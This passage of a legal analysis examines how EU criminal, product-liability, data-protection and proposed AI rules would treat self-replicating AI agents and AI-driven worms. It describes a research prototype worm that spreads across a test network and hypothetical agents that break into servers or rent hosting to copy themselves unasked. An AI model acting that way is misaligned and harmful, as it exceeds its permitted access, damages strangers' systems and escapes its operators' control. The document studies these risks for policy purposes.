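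Securing the carriers does not prevent copying that exploits no security weakness. Suppose an agent rents a server with its operator's credit card and installs an unauthorised copy of itself there. The server can comply with the Cyber Resilience Act and the hosting company with NIS2, since nobody has broken into anything. As long as the bill is paid and the copy attacks nobody, neither law gives the hosting company a reason to shut the copy down.

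## A worm released by a person, and a worm nobody released

Security rules make it harder for a worm to spread, but they bind manufacturers and network operators, not the person who releases the worm. Criminal law binds everyone, and its offences depend on what someone did to another person's computer and what they intended. A worm's author can therefore be guilty whether or not a language model steers the worm. Relying on intent becomes a problem when a worm spreads without anyone intending it to.

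### A prototype on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) presents a working AI-driven worm. The worm runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor. When it takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it installs the model there. Weaker machines carry only the surrounding program and send their queries to an infected machine that has the model. No company can stop the worm by closing an account, and it has no central server to switch off.

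The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average, the worm correctly identified a weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy on 20.4, or about 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations. (The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network under the worm's control, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is the worm's success rate on the 31.3 machines where it had identified a weakness.)

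Palisade's agents had already broken into machines and copied their own weights, but each of their targets had one easily exploited weakness in a web application. Guan and colleagues' worm faced many kinds of machines and weaknesses. It also used security advisories that it read during the run to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. A conventional worm stops spreading once owners have fixed the flaws its author chose, but this one could look for others.

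The test network was still easy to spread through. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers also supplied ready-made tools for installing copies, because the model kept making mistakes without them. Even so, only 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. The experiment shows that one worm can adapt to varied machines, but not that it could survive in a company that was looking for it.

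The paper had not yet been peer-reviewed when Mogensen (2026) reported on it for Scientific American in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*. The researchers have withheld the model's name and parts of the design, which is responsible but makes the result harder to check. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, where several of the researchers work, called it a "wake-up call" and added that the same technology can help defenders find and fix weaknesses.

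### Which offences a worm commits

*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) lists attacks on information systems that member states must treat as crimes. It sets minimum rules, so national law may be stricter. It does not apply in Denmark. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, is an international treaty that sets out similar offences.

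| What the worm does | Offence in the directive | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a protected machine | Illegal access (Article 3) | The worm must get past a security measure |
| Installs itself or changes files | Illegal data interference (Article 5) | The case may be too minor |
| Disables a machine or knocks a website offline | Illegal system interference (Article 4) | The disruption must be serious |
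| Reads data in transit | Illegal interception (Article 6) | The transmission must be non-public |
| Rents a server with its operator's credit card | None | The hosting company has allowed the access |

In every case the act must be intentional and "without right", which broadly means without the owner's permission or other legal authority.

Because it requires that a security measure be breached, the directive does not oblige states to treat entering a television box without a password as illegal access. The convention leaves the choice to each state. But a worm also has to install itself, which alters the data on the box. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention counts the input of viruses and similar code as data interference, so an owner who never set a password still has some protection.

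These offences fit text-based worms less well. According to the same report, merely sending someone an email or a file is not access. Hidden instructions that make an assistant halve the figures in a document clearly alter data. If they only make the assistant copy a message into its outgoing emails, a prosecutor would have to argue that the unwanted text itself interferes with data, or that there is enough of it to seriously hinder the system.

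These offences do not cover a copy on a properly rented server, even if the hosting company's terms forbid self-replicating software. Recital 17 of the directive says that a breach of terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only reason the access is unauthorised.

None of these offences depends on how a worm chooses its next target. In the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY Guidances Notes* (2013), the convention's member countries explain that it avoids words such as "worms" and "viruses" because they would soon have made it obsolete. The countries apply it according to what malware does. By November 2025 the committee had adopted 14 such notes, on subjects from botnets to ransomware, and none has artificial intelligence in its title, according to its *Guidance Notes* (2025). A note on AI would probably add little for worms with a human author.

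The European Commission saw no need to amend the directive in its 2017 review, according to Parltrack's *2010/0273(COD) Judicial cooperation in criminal matters*, a copy of parliamentary records. At that time, nobody had to consider a software agent that breaks into a server without being asked to.

### A criminal who wants the worm to spread

The person in Portugal who built an agent, told it to spread and infected a television box in Austria wanted the agent to enter other people's machines. It hardly matters that a model picked the machines and the methods, because the author of an ordinary worm also does not know in advance which computers it will reach.

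The European Union directive requires national law to set a maximum prison sentence of at least two years for the main offences, except in minor cases. For system or data interference, the maximum must be at least three years if a tool built mainly for such attacks affects a significant number of systems. It must be at least five years if the attack causes serious damage, hits critical infrastructure or is carried out by a criminal organisation.

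The three-year rule is the closest the directive comes to punishing self-replication, since copying increases the number of victims. But the directive does not define a "significant number", so it is unclear whether a worm that reached 20 machines, about as many as the prototype did, would qualify.

Someone who writes a worm may be guilty even before releasing it. Article 7 covers the production, sale and distribution of programs designed or adapted primarily for these offences, if the person intends somebody to use them to commit one. The convention also covers possession, although states can opt out of much of its offence on tools. An agent built to break into machines and copy itself there would count as a program of this kind, but an open-weight model would not, because people use it for many purposes. The convention's drafters considered and rejected covering every program that somebody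 might misuse.

This probably also protects the person in Poland who retrained the model so that it no longer refused requests. The retrained model is still general, and knowing that a criminal might download it does not amount to intending a crime. The case against them would be much stronger if they had adapted the model specifically for breaking into machines and offered it on a criminal forum.

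Both Portugal and Austria could prosecute the worm's author. Under Article 12, a state has jurisdiction if either the offender or the attacked system was on its territory. An author outside the EU could therefore face charges in Austria, but Austrian authorities would still have to find the author and obtain extradition.

### A researcher whose test escapes

Guan and colleagues attacked machines in their own test environment, so nobody accessed those machines without right. Their worm looks very much like a tool for committing offences, but the tools offence requires direct intent that somebody use the program for a crime. Recital 16 of the directive explains that this requirement is meant to protect people who make such programs to test security, and the convention expressly excludes tools for authorised testing. For the same reason, the researchers' plan to share the worm with vetted colleagues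 should not be an offence.

The law gives less protection to a researcher who tests a stranger's television box to see whether a worm could enter it, because good motives are not permission. A prosecutor might regard the case as minor, and Recital 12 encourages, but does not require, states to provide legal ways to find and report security flaws. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, some countries chose a narrower offence of illegal access partly because hacking had sometimes revealed weaknesses in security.

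Suppose a worm like the prototype escapes from a university laboratory through a badly configured connection and infects 500 computers. The researcher did not intend to enter any of them, so the directive does not require any state to punish the researcher, however careless they were. The university may still discipline the researcher, and the computers' owners may claim compensation, whether or not the researcher committed one of these offences.

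The well-known Morris worm falls somewhere in between. Robert Morris, an American student, released it deliberately in 1988 but said he had not meant it to disrupt computers. A US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he had meant to enter the machines, not to damage them. Under European law, the answer might differ by offence. Morris intended the access and the installation, but according to the explanatory report, system interference requires an intent to seriously hinder a computer system.

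A researcher who discovers that the worm has escaped to 500 strangers' computers and keeps it running to collect better data now intends the access that follows. Failing to stop it is a harder case, because liability for doing nothing depends on national law. German law, for example, can impose a duty to act on a person who created the danger. A researcher who can stop a worm has little excuse for letting it run, so the containment features that Guan and colleagues built into their worm are useful legally as well as technically.

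### A company whose agent spreads unasked

Suppose a company sells an agent that keeps customers' websites running as cheaply as possible. The agent runs short of computing power and, without being told to, breaks into another firm's server and installs a copy of itself there. Before the launch, an engineer had reported that the agent did something similar in one of a hundred test runs, and a manager had approved the launch anyway.

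The break-in has all the outward features of illegal access and data interference. Whether anyone committed a crime depends on the manager's state of mind and on what "intentionally" means. The directive does not define the word, and the convention's drafters agreed to leave its exact meaning to national law.

In German law, intent includes conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*), where a person sees a result as possible and accepts it. A person who sees the same possibility but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. French law generally treats consciously accepting a risk as serious carelessness, not intent, and its offence of illegal access requires the person to act "fraudulently". The same manager could therefore be guilty under German law but not under French law.

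Even in Berlin, the engineer's report would not be enough by itself. The manager could answer that the company had added safeguards and expected them to work. That is more believable for an agent that runs 20 times a year than for one that runs 10,000 times a month. If the safeguards did nothing, a rate of one in a hundred would mean about 100 break-ins a month for the busier agent, and it would be hard to trust that none would happen. A court would want to know whether anybody had retested the agent with the safeguards in place.

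This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that tests its agents carefully produces written evidence that it foresaw the danger, while one that tests nothing can truthfully say it did not. The careful company should not be worse off if it acted on what it found, since it can also point to its safeguards. But a crime that requires intent gives nobody a reason to look for the danger. Engineers who thought they were running a test inside a simulation, as in the laboratory incidents of 2026, would have an even stronger defence.

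The directive sets only a minimum, so member states may go further and punish recklessness. British law does so for impairing computers, although the defendant must also know that the act was unauthorised.

### Whether the company itself is liable

If the manager had the required intent, the company could be liable too. Article 10(1) of the European Union directive covers offences that a person in a leading position commits for the company's benefit. The sanctions must include fines and may include closing the business.

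Article 10(2) looks more promising for cases where an agent acts unasked, because a company can be liable under it if a leading person's failure to supervise allowed "a person under its authority" to commit an offence for the company's benefit. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the parallel rule in the convention requires reasonable measures to prevent such offences, and what is reasonable depends on the type and size of the business and on established good practice. A court could apply that standard to an AI company without much difficulty.

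But Article 10(2) applies only if a person has committed an offence. In our case, only software entered the server under the company's authority. The convention is even clearer, because it refers to a "natural person acting under its authority". The explanatory report mentions "agents" of a company, but the word refers to human representatives. On the plain wording, supervision that fails to stop a program does not make the company liable under Article 10(2).

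One way round this would be to treat the software itself as an offender. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law scholar, argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that an AI system could in principle meet the requirements of a crime, including the mental ones. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend argued in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016) that present systems cannot be criminally blamed, and that the people operating them should be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

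The second view is more convincing, because punishing a program would achieve no more than shutting it down. Hallevy's argument would not satisfy Article 10(2) either, since a program that could meet the elements of a crime would still not be a "person" under the directive. But Gless and her co-authors prefer liability for negligence, which the directive does not require.

National courts may have more room to hold a company criminally liable. Dutch law, for example, can treat a company as the offender if the conduct took place within its sphere and can reasonably be attributed to it. A Dutch prosecutor might argue that the actions of an agent running on the company's account and doing its work meet this test. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent, perhaps by showing that the company knew of earlier break-ins and accepted them.

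The benefit requirement is another obstacle. The agent in our example got free computing power for a job the company had sold, which arguably benefited the company. But an agent that made 500 useless copies of itself would only have embarrassed the company and cost it money.

Oddly, Recital 26 of the directive encourages states to provide for liability where a company has clearly failed to protect its systems against cyberattacks, but not where it has clearly failed to stop its own software from attacking others.

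As with the researcher, the company's defence becomes weaker once it knows about the copy. If the server's owner complains and the manager leaves the copy running because the computing power is free, there is now a human decision, an intent and a benefit. The gap in criminal law therefore mainly concerns the time before anybody notices, which may be when software that spreads between machines does most of its damage.

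### Why the AI Act's prohibitions do not help

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain practices, including social scoring and several uses of biometric data, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus added only the two bans on sexual content mentioned earlier. The list does not include self-replication or breaking into computers.

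One prohibition concerns the exploitation of "vulnerabilities", meaning those that people have because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, not flaws in software.

The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques comes closer to covering a worm. If a worm's model writes emails that trick employees into installing the worm, this could be a prohibited practice, provided the deception materially distorts the employees' decisions and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The ban covers techniques that have this effect even if it was not their objective, so it is less demanding than the criminal offences in this respect. But it applies to the deception, not the copying. The agent that broke into a server at night deceived no employee, and the prototype worm could spread without writing to anyone.

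The fines would also add little against the person in Portugal, who already faces prison. They matter more to a company, but in that case Article 5 does not cover a copy that nobody asked the software to make.

### Copies that keep running after an arrest

Arresting the author and seizing their computers would not stop a worm designed like the prototype, because every infected machine with a suitable processor could still direct further copies.

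Article 19 of the Budapest Convention requires states to let their authorities search computers on their territory and remove data from them or make it inaccessible. The authorities must also be able to order anyone who knows how a system works to provide reasonable information. That could help with an escaped research worm, whose makers know how to contain it, though a suspect may be able to refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination.

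These powers suit a search of one suspect's computer better than a clean-up of thousands of victims' machines. Whether the police may delete a worm from all of them at once depends on national law. The powers also stop at the border, so the Portuguese police would need Austria's help with the television box. The European Union directive requires each state to have a contact point available at all hours, which must say within eight hours whether it will answer an urgent request. At its pace on the small test network, the prototype would have infected about one more machine in eight hours, but a fast conventional worm could do far more damage in that time.

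Police have removed malware remotely before. In January 2021, authorities from several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a widespread malware, and used them to distribute an update that uninstalled it that April. This worked because infected computers accepted instructions from those servers. Police could not remove a worm with no central control this way unless its author had built in a channel for instructions or investigators found a flaw in it.

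The remaining option is to act through hosting companies and internet providers. Recital 23 of the directive mentions that service providers could help to shut down compromised systems as a last resort, in accordance with national law. A hosting company can switch off an infected server, and an internet provider can isolate an infected household, as in the Mirai experiment. Neither needs the cooperation of the worm's author, but the recital does not oblige them to act.

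The convention's powers are for specific criminal investigations and proceedings. When an agent has spread without being told to, the police can use these powers while they suspect that somebody released it deliberately. If they conclude that nobody had the required intent, there may be no offence left to investigate, and they will need another legal basis to remove the copies.

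## Compensation for damage done by a copy

Victims of a worm who want compensation need civil law, even if its author is convicted. The most important EU law here is the new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market or first go into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

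### One copy, two victims

Suppose a company in Lyon starts selling an agent in January 2027 that frees up storage space by deleting unneeded files. A dental practice in Munich buys it. The agent runs short of computing power, finds login details and installs a copy of itself on the accountant's computer. That copy installs a second on a web designer's computer, and the second installs a third on a family's home server. The third copy deletes the family's photographs from the server, along with the ordering system of a limited company through which one of the parents sells pottery.

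A data recovery service charges the family €900 and retrieves 8,000 of their 12,000 photographs. The pottery company cannot take orders for a week. It normally makes 30 sales a day at a profit of €20 each, so it loses €4,200 in profit.

Under Article 5, any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation. The family can therefore claim even though they never bought the agent. The pottery company is a legal person, so it has no claim under the directive.

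The parent would not do much better as a sole trader. Article 6 covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a van used for both deliveries and holidays is still covered. The exclusion for data is broader and applies to any professional use, so a family photograph that also appears in the shop's catalogue is not covered. Lost orders are a purely economic loss, which does not by itself give rise to a claim.

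Some sole traders may still be able to recover lost profit, because the directive covers all material losses that result from a listed kind of damage. If the copy had ruined a computer that the parent also used privately, the lost profit might count as a result of that damage. It is less clear whether a working computer with its files deleted counts as damaged property.

The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive adds private data to the damage people can claim for and drops a €500 threshold for property claims. The family can claim the €900 because the cost of restoring data counts as a material loss. If they had kept a free backup, they would have had no such loss.

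The other 4,000 photographs are harder to value because they have almost no market price, and the directive compensates sentimental loss only as far as national law does. If the service had seen at once that nothing was recoverable and charged nothing, the family might have received less compensation despite losing more photographs.

### Whether the agent is defective

The directive expressly treats software as a product. Under recital 13 of the final text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information and source code alone are not products, so a message that spreads between email assistants is probably not one either, although an assistant that acts on it may be defective.

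A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Few people would expect a program for tidying files to enter strangers' computers. Under Article 7, courts must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after its release, and according to Recital 32, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The company in Lyon therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody programmed the agent to spread, and a warning in the manual would not be enough either.

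Article 7 also mentions cybersecurity, so the manufacturer of the family's server may be liable too if the copy got in through a weakness that made the server less safe than the public may expect. The family could then claim the full amount from either company.

The family has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The company has the test reports, the design documents and perhaps records of what its agents did, while the family has a wiped server. Under Article 9, once the family presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may also have to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form.

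However, the directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties to the case. The dental practice, the accountant and the web designer hold the logs needed to trace the copy, and only national law can make them hand those logs over. The family may not know at first which company's agent it was. The three-year period for bringing a claim starts only when they know, or should know, who the responsible company is, but in most cases the right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market.

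Several presumptions make proof easier:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction.
- If the family proves a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link.
- If proof remains excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, the family only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

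Breaking into a house server and deleting its contents looks like an obvious malfunction. The rule on typical damage is less useful, because courts are supposed to rely mainly on similar cases and have hardly any for self-copying agents. The presumption for breaking safety rules will become more useful in December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act's security duties start to apply. The third presumption suits the family best, since under Recital 48 a claimant need not explain how an AI system works. The company can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

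According to Recital 30, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The drafters were probably thinking of factory goods, but the reasoning fits identical copies of a program very well and could be valuable if there are many victims.

### Whose product is the copy?

The company could argue that it never placed the copy on the market. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and nobody supplied the third copy to anyone. The directive leaves open whether a copy that software makes of itself is still the manufacturer's product. The copy consists of the company's code, which supports the family's claim, but breaking into a server is hardly commercial supply, which supports the company's defence.

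The family can avoid this question by basing the claim on the agent that the dental practice bought, which is certainly a product that the company placed on the market. That agent was defective because it could copy itself onto other people's computers, and the defect led to the loss of the photographs. If a faulty fridge starts a fire that spreads next door, the neighbours can likewise base their claim on the fridge, even though the fire did the damage.

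The weak point of this argument is causation. Three nearly identical copies in a row should not make causation hard to prove. If the agent had rewritten itself over 50 generations, the company could more plausibly argue that something other than the original defect caused the damage. No court has yet had to decide how far the chain of causation can extend.

The defence is much stronger if an agent escapes during testing, because the company may not have placed the original on the market. The family could argue that the company had put the agent into service, which means first using it in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. An internal test in Dublin might qualify, since the directive also covers manufacturers that develop products for their own use. A test in California would not qualify, unless a court treated the copy's arrival in Munich as its first use.

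A related defence is that the product left the company's control against the company's will. Gianmarco Gori told Soares that with AI this raises the question of whether a company can just say it did not want the incident to happen, or whether its precautions matter. Recital 49 partly answers this, because it covers cases where "a person other than themselves" caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. This fits a thief who steals unreleased weights, but not an agent that leaves by itself, because software is not a person. The defence also does not help a company that had already sold the agent.

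### Later defects and other people's mistakes

The company could also argue that the agent was harmless when it left Lyon and learned to copy itself later. Article 11 normally frees a manufacturer from liability if the defect probably arose after the sale. But it makes an exception for defects caused by software, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has control, so the defence fails if the company can update the agent at the dental practice.

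It might succeed for a copy that has switched off its updates. This would be strange, because the company's position would improve as its software became harder to control. The family's best reply is again to rely on the original agent, whose design allowed it to develop this behaviour.

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission, such as the accountant's weak password, does not reduce the company's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The same applies if a hacker exploited a weakness in the agent. But a court may reduce the family's compensation if they were also at fault, for example by negligently ignoring security updates for their server.

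Finally, the company could claim that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew. Criminal law can favour a company that never looked for the danger, but this defence does not. After the published replication experiments of 2024 to 2026, a company selling an agent in 2027 would struggle to show that unwanted copying was undiscoverable.

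### Open-source agents and model companies

If volunteers had written the agent and published it for free, the family would have no claim under the directive, which excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the company in Lyon had built its product on the volunteers' program, the company would also be liable for defects in their code, but the volunteers would still not be liable.

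Open-source software is covered if its supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data and uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether model weights are covered when a business gives them away to attract customers to its paid services. The business has a commercial motive, but coverage may depend on how closely the weights are connected to those services.

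The company that made the underlying model could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. It could argue that the fault lay in how the company in Lyon designed the agent, for instance by giving it unrestricted permission to run commands. If the model company proved this, it would escape liability, but the company in Lyon would remain liable.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim against its importer or authorised representative in the Union. If nobody can be held liable, Article 8 allows, but does not require, states to use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money. Such a scheme could help victims of a worm whose author nobody can find, provided that a defective product caused the damage.

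### What is left for the pottery company

The directive leaves national rules on fault in place, and they give the pottery company its best chance of compensation. It would have to prove that the company in Lyon was careless, that the carelessness caused the loss, and that national law compensates this kind of loss.

The last point varies between countries. German law generally does not compensate a purely economic loss caused by carelessness, but some German courts have treated deleting data from a storage device as damage to the device. The pottery company would therefore have a reasonable claim if it owned the server and a weaker one if the server belonged to the parents. French law has no general rule against compensating purely economic loss.

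Proving carelessness would probably be harder. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions apply only to claims made under it, so the pottery company could not use them, even though the same copy did the damage on the same machine. The company might need an expert report on how the agent was designed and tested, which could easily cost more than the €4,200 it had lost.

Unlike the directive, fault law applies even if a product has not reached the market. If an agent deleted the photographs during an internal test, the family could sue the company for carelessness, although the claim would be expensive to prove. The four members of the European Parliament therefore overstate their case when they say, according to The New Indian Express, that current rules leave Europeans "unprotected" during testing.

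### Data protection claims

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to compensation, for distress as well as financial loss, when somebody breaks its rules on personal data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must prove their distress, but that it need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Photographs of identifiable people are personal data, and deleting them counts as processing, so the family could receive compensation under the GDPR for the 4,000 lost photographs where national product liability rules do not provide it.

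Finding somebody to claim against is difficult. The GDPR holds liable "controllers", the people or organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and "processors", which handle data for them. The copy cannot be either because it is not a person. The dental practice decided to clean up only its own files, not a stranger's. The company in Lyon wrote the software, but that does not normally make it the controller of whatever data the software later processes.

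The family could argue that the company is the controller because it chose both the purpose (freeing up storage) and the means (an agent that decides what to delete). This is reasonable if the copies still send data to the company's servers or use a model there. The argument is much weaker for a copy that runs entirely by itself, which may have no controller. If the company finds out about such a copy and starts using data the copy collects, the company becomes the controller of that data.

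The law is clearer about data the agent carries with it. Suppose its memory contains notes on the practice's patients and it takes them to the accountant's computer. The practice is the controller of those notes and must compensate patients harmed by inadequate security, unless it proves it was not in any way responsible.

The pottery company cannot claim compensation under the GDPR, because that right protects individuals. The company was the controller of its customers' names and addresses on the server, so those customers could even seek compensation from it if its poor security caused them damage.

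| Loss | Product Liability Directive | National fault law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family's €900 recovery bill | Yes | Yes, if they prove fault | Only if there is a liable controller or processor |
| The family's distress at losing 4,000 photographs | Only if national law compensates it | Varies by country | Only if there is a liable controller or processor |
| The pottery company's €4,200 | No | Perhaps, if it proves fault | No |

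### The liability directive that the EU dropped

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. Both companies and individuals could have relied on it.

It would have helped the pottery company only a little. A program that tidies up storage is not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. For a system that is not high-risk, the presumption of a causal link would have applied only if the court found that link excessively difficult to prove, which is plausible here. Even with the presumption, the company would have had to prove carelessness without a right to see the documents.

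The proposal met opposition early. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member of Parliament who had heard from many stakeholders that existing law covered every known case. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the file, replied that the proposal would bring some order to 27 different national liability laws. The pottery company's case supports Voss, since its chances of compensation depend heavily on which country's law applies.

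In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). That May, Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). The Commission confirmed its decision in July despite resistance from some lawmakers and governments (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

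Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* dates the formal withdrawal of the AI liability proposal to 6 October 2025. On 3 December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court. MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reports that an overwhelming majority opposed a challenge and that the centre-right, Voss's own political family, was solidly against it.

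By then the committee had received a study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), that recommended going further than the withdrawn text. It proposed liability without fault for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to victims, so that a victim would not have to work out which of several companies made the mistake. But this would not help in our example either, because the agent is not high-risk.

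### The call to bring it back

The 2026 test incidents revived the debate. In September, Voss, Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak of the Dutch Greens and Michael McNamara from Ireland called for an AI Liability Act. According to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*, they want companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be liable even for harm that nobody foresaw, and both people and businesses to be able to claim compensation. The proposal to let businesses claim matters most for the pottery company.

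Parliament debated the subject on 22 October during a wider discussion of global AI rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), she wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

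Her comparison supports her argument less than it seems to. The new Product Liability Directive already treats a defective agent much like a defective charger. It does not clearly cover products still in testing, and it does not protect businesses, so a pottery company could not claim under it for an exploding charger either.

The AI Act does not settle who is liable for damage done by a copy. As Benifei pointed out in an interview, fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating the victims. Yet Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. She also raised a legitimate concern about competitiveness, arguing that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern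 AI At Home and Abroad*).

Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a better defence of the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant, and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. His point about existing law is largely right for the family but not for the pottery company.

Supporters of new rules also dispute that liability holds back business. In *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, Kai Zenner argues that clear rules would let companies price a risk that is now uncertain, which would encourage them to adopt AI. Zenner works for Voss, so he is not neutral, but the pottery company's €4,200 loss illustrates his point. An insurer can price a known duty to pay much more easily than a dispute about carelessness under 27 national laws. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested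 a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc's article.

By late November the debate had apparently not led the Commission to propose new liability rules, although its Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, includes rules for agents that buy things for consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the proposal treats an agent following a consumer's instructions as acting for that consumer. That is sensible for shopping, but it does not settle who is responsible for a copy that nobody instructed.

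## Proposals for rules specific to self-replication

Compensation helps only after a copy has done damage. Some scientists, campaigners and lawyers want rules that apply earlier and either forbid AI systems from copying themselves or require a record of every copy.

### Red lines

The best-known wording is in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Under its first red line, an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The statement came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, held the meeting with the Beijing Academy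 of AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

As a legal rule, this would forbid a great deal. The words "be able to" refer to an ability, which 11 of the 32 systems in the second Fudan experiment already had under favorable conditions. The rule also requires both approval and assistance. A cloud service that automatically starts extra instances of a chatbot at night has its operator's approval but runs without human assistance. An agent that launches a sub-agent on the same model has arguably created a system of similar ability.

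The signatories wrote a consensus statement rather than a statute, but they did suggest how to enforce it. Countries would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, and access to global markets would depend on a country's rules meeting the common standard. Another joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommends immediately terminating a system, "including all copies", if a red line is crossed. A company could terminate only the copies that depend on its servers.

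Self-replication has become less prominent in the IDAIS series since then. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes a statement from the fifth meeting that puts cyberattacks and biological misuse first and mentions loss of control among the broader challenges ahead.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, has much wider support, with more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, and over 90 organisations. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The call itself doesn't mention self-replication, but the questions and answers beside the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, do. They list, as an example of a possible red line, a ban on developing and deploying systems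 "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording drops the requirement of assistance but still targets what systems are able to do.

The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, so signing it does not imply support for a ban on self-replication. The signatories include Benifei; Sergey Lagodinsky, another member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

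In September 2026 the two organisers and a third group published a follow-up, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). It calls for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, so it too emphasises something other than copying.

Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But at a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports the new one-year target. At the same summit, French President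 Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed his Paris Call for AI Security.

### Registering every copy

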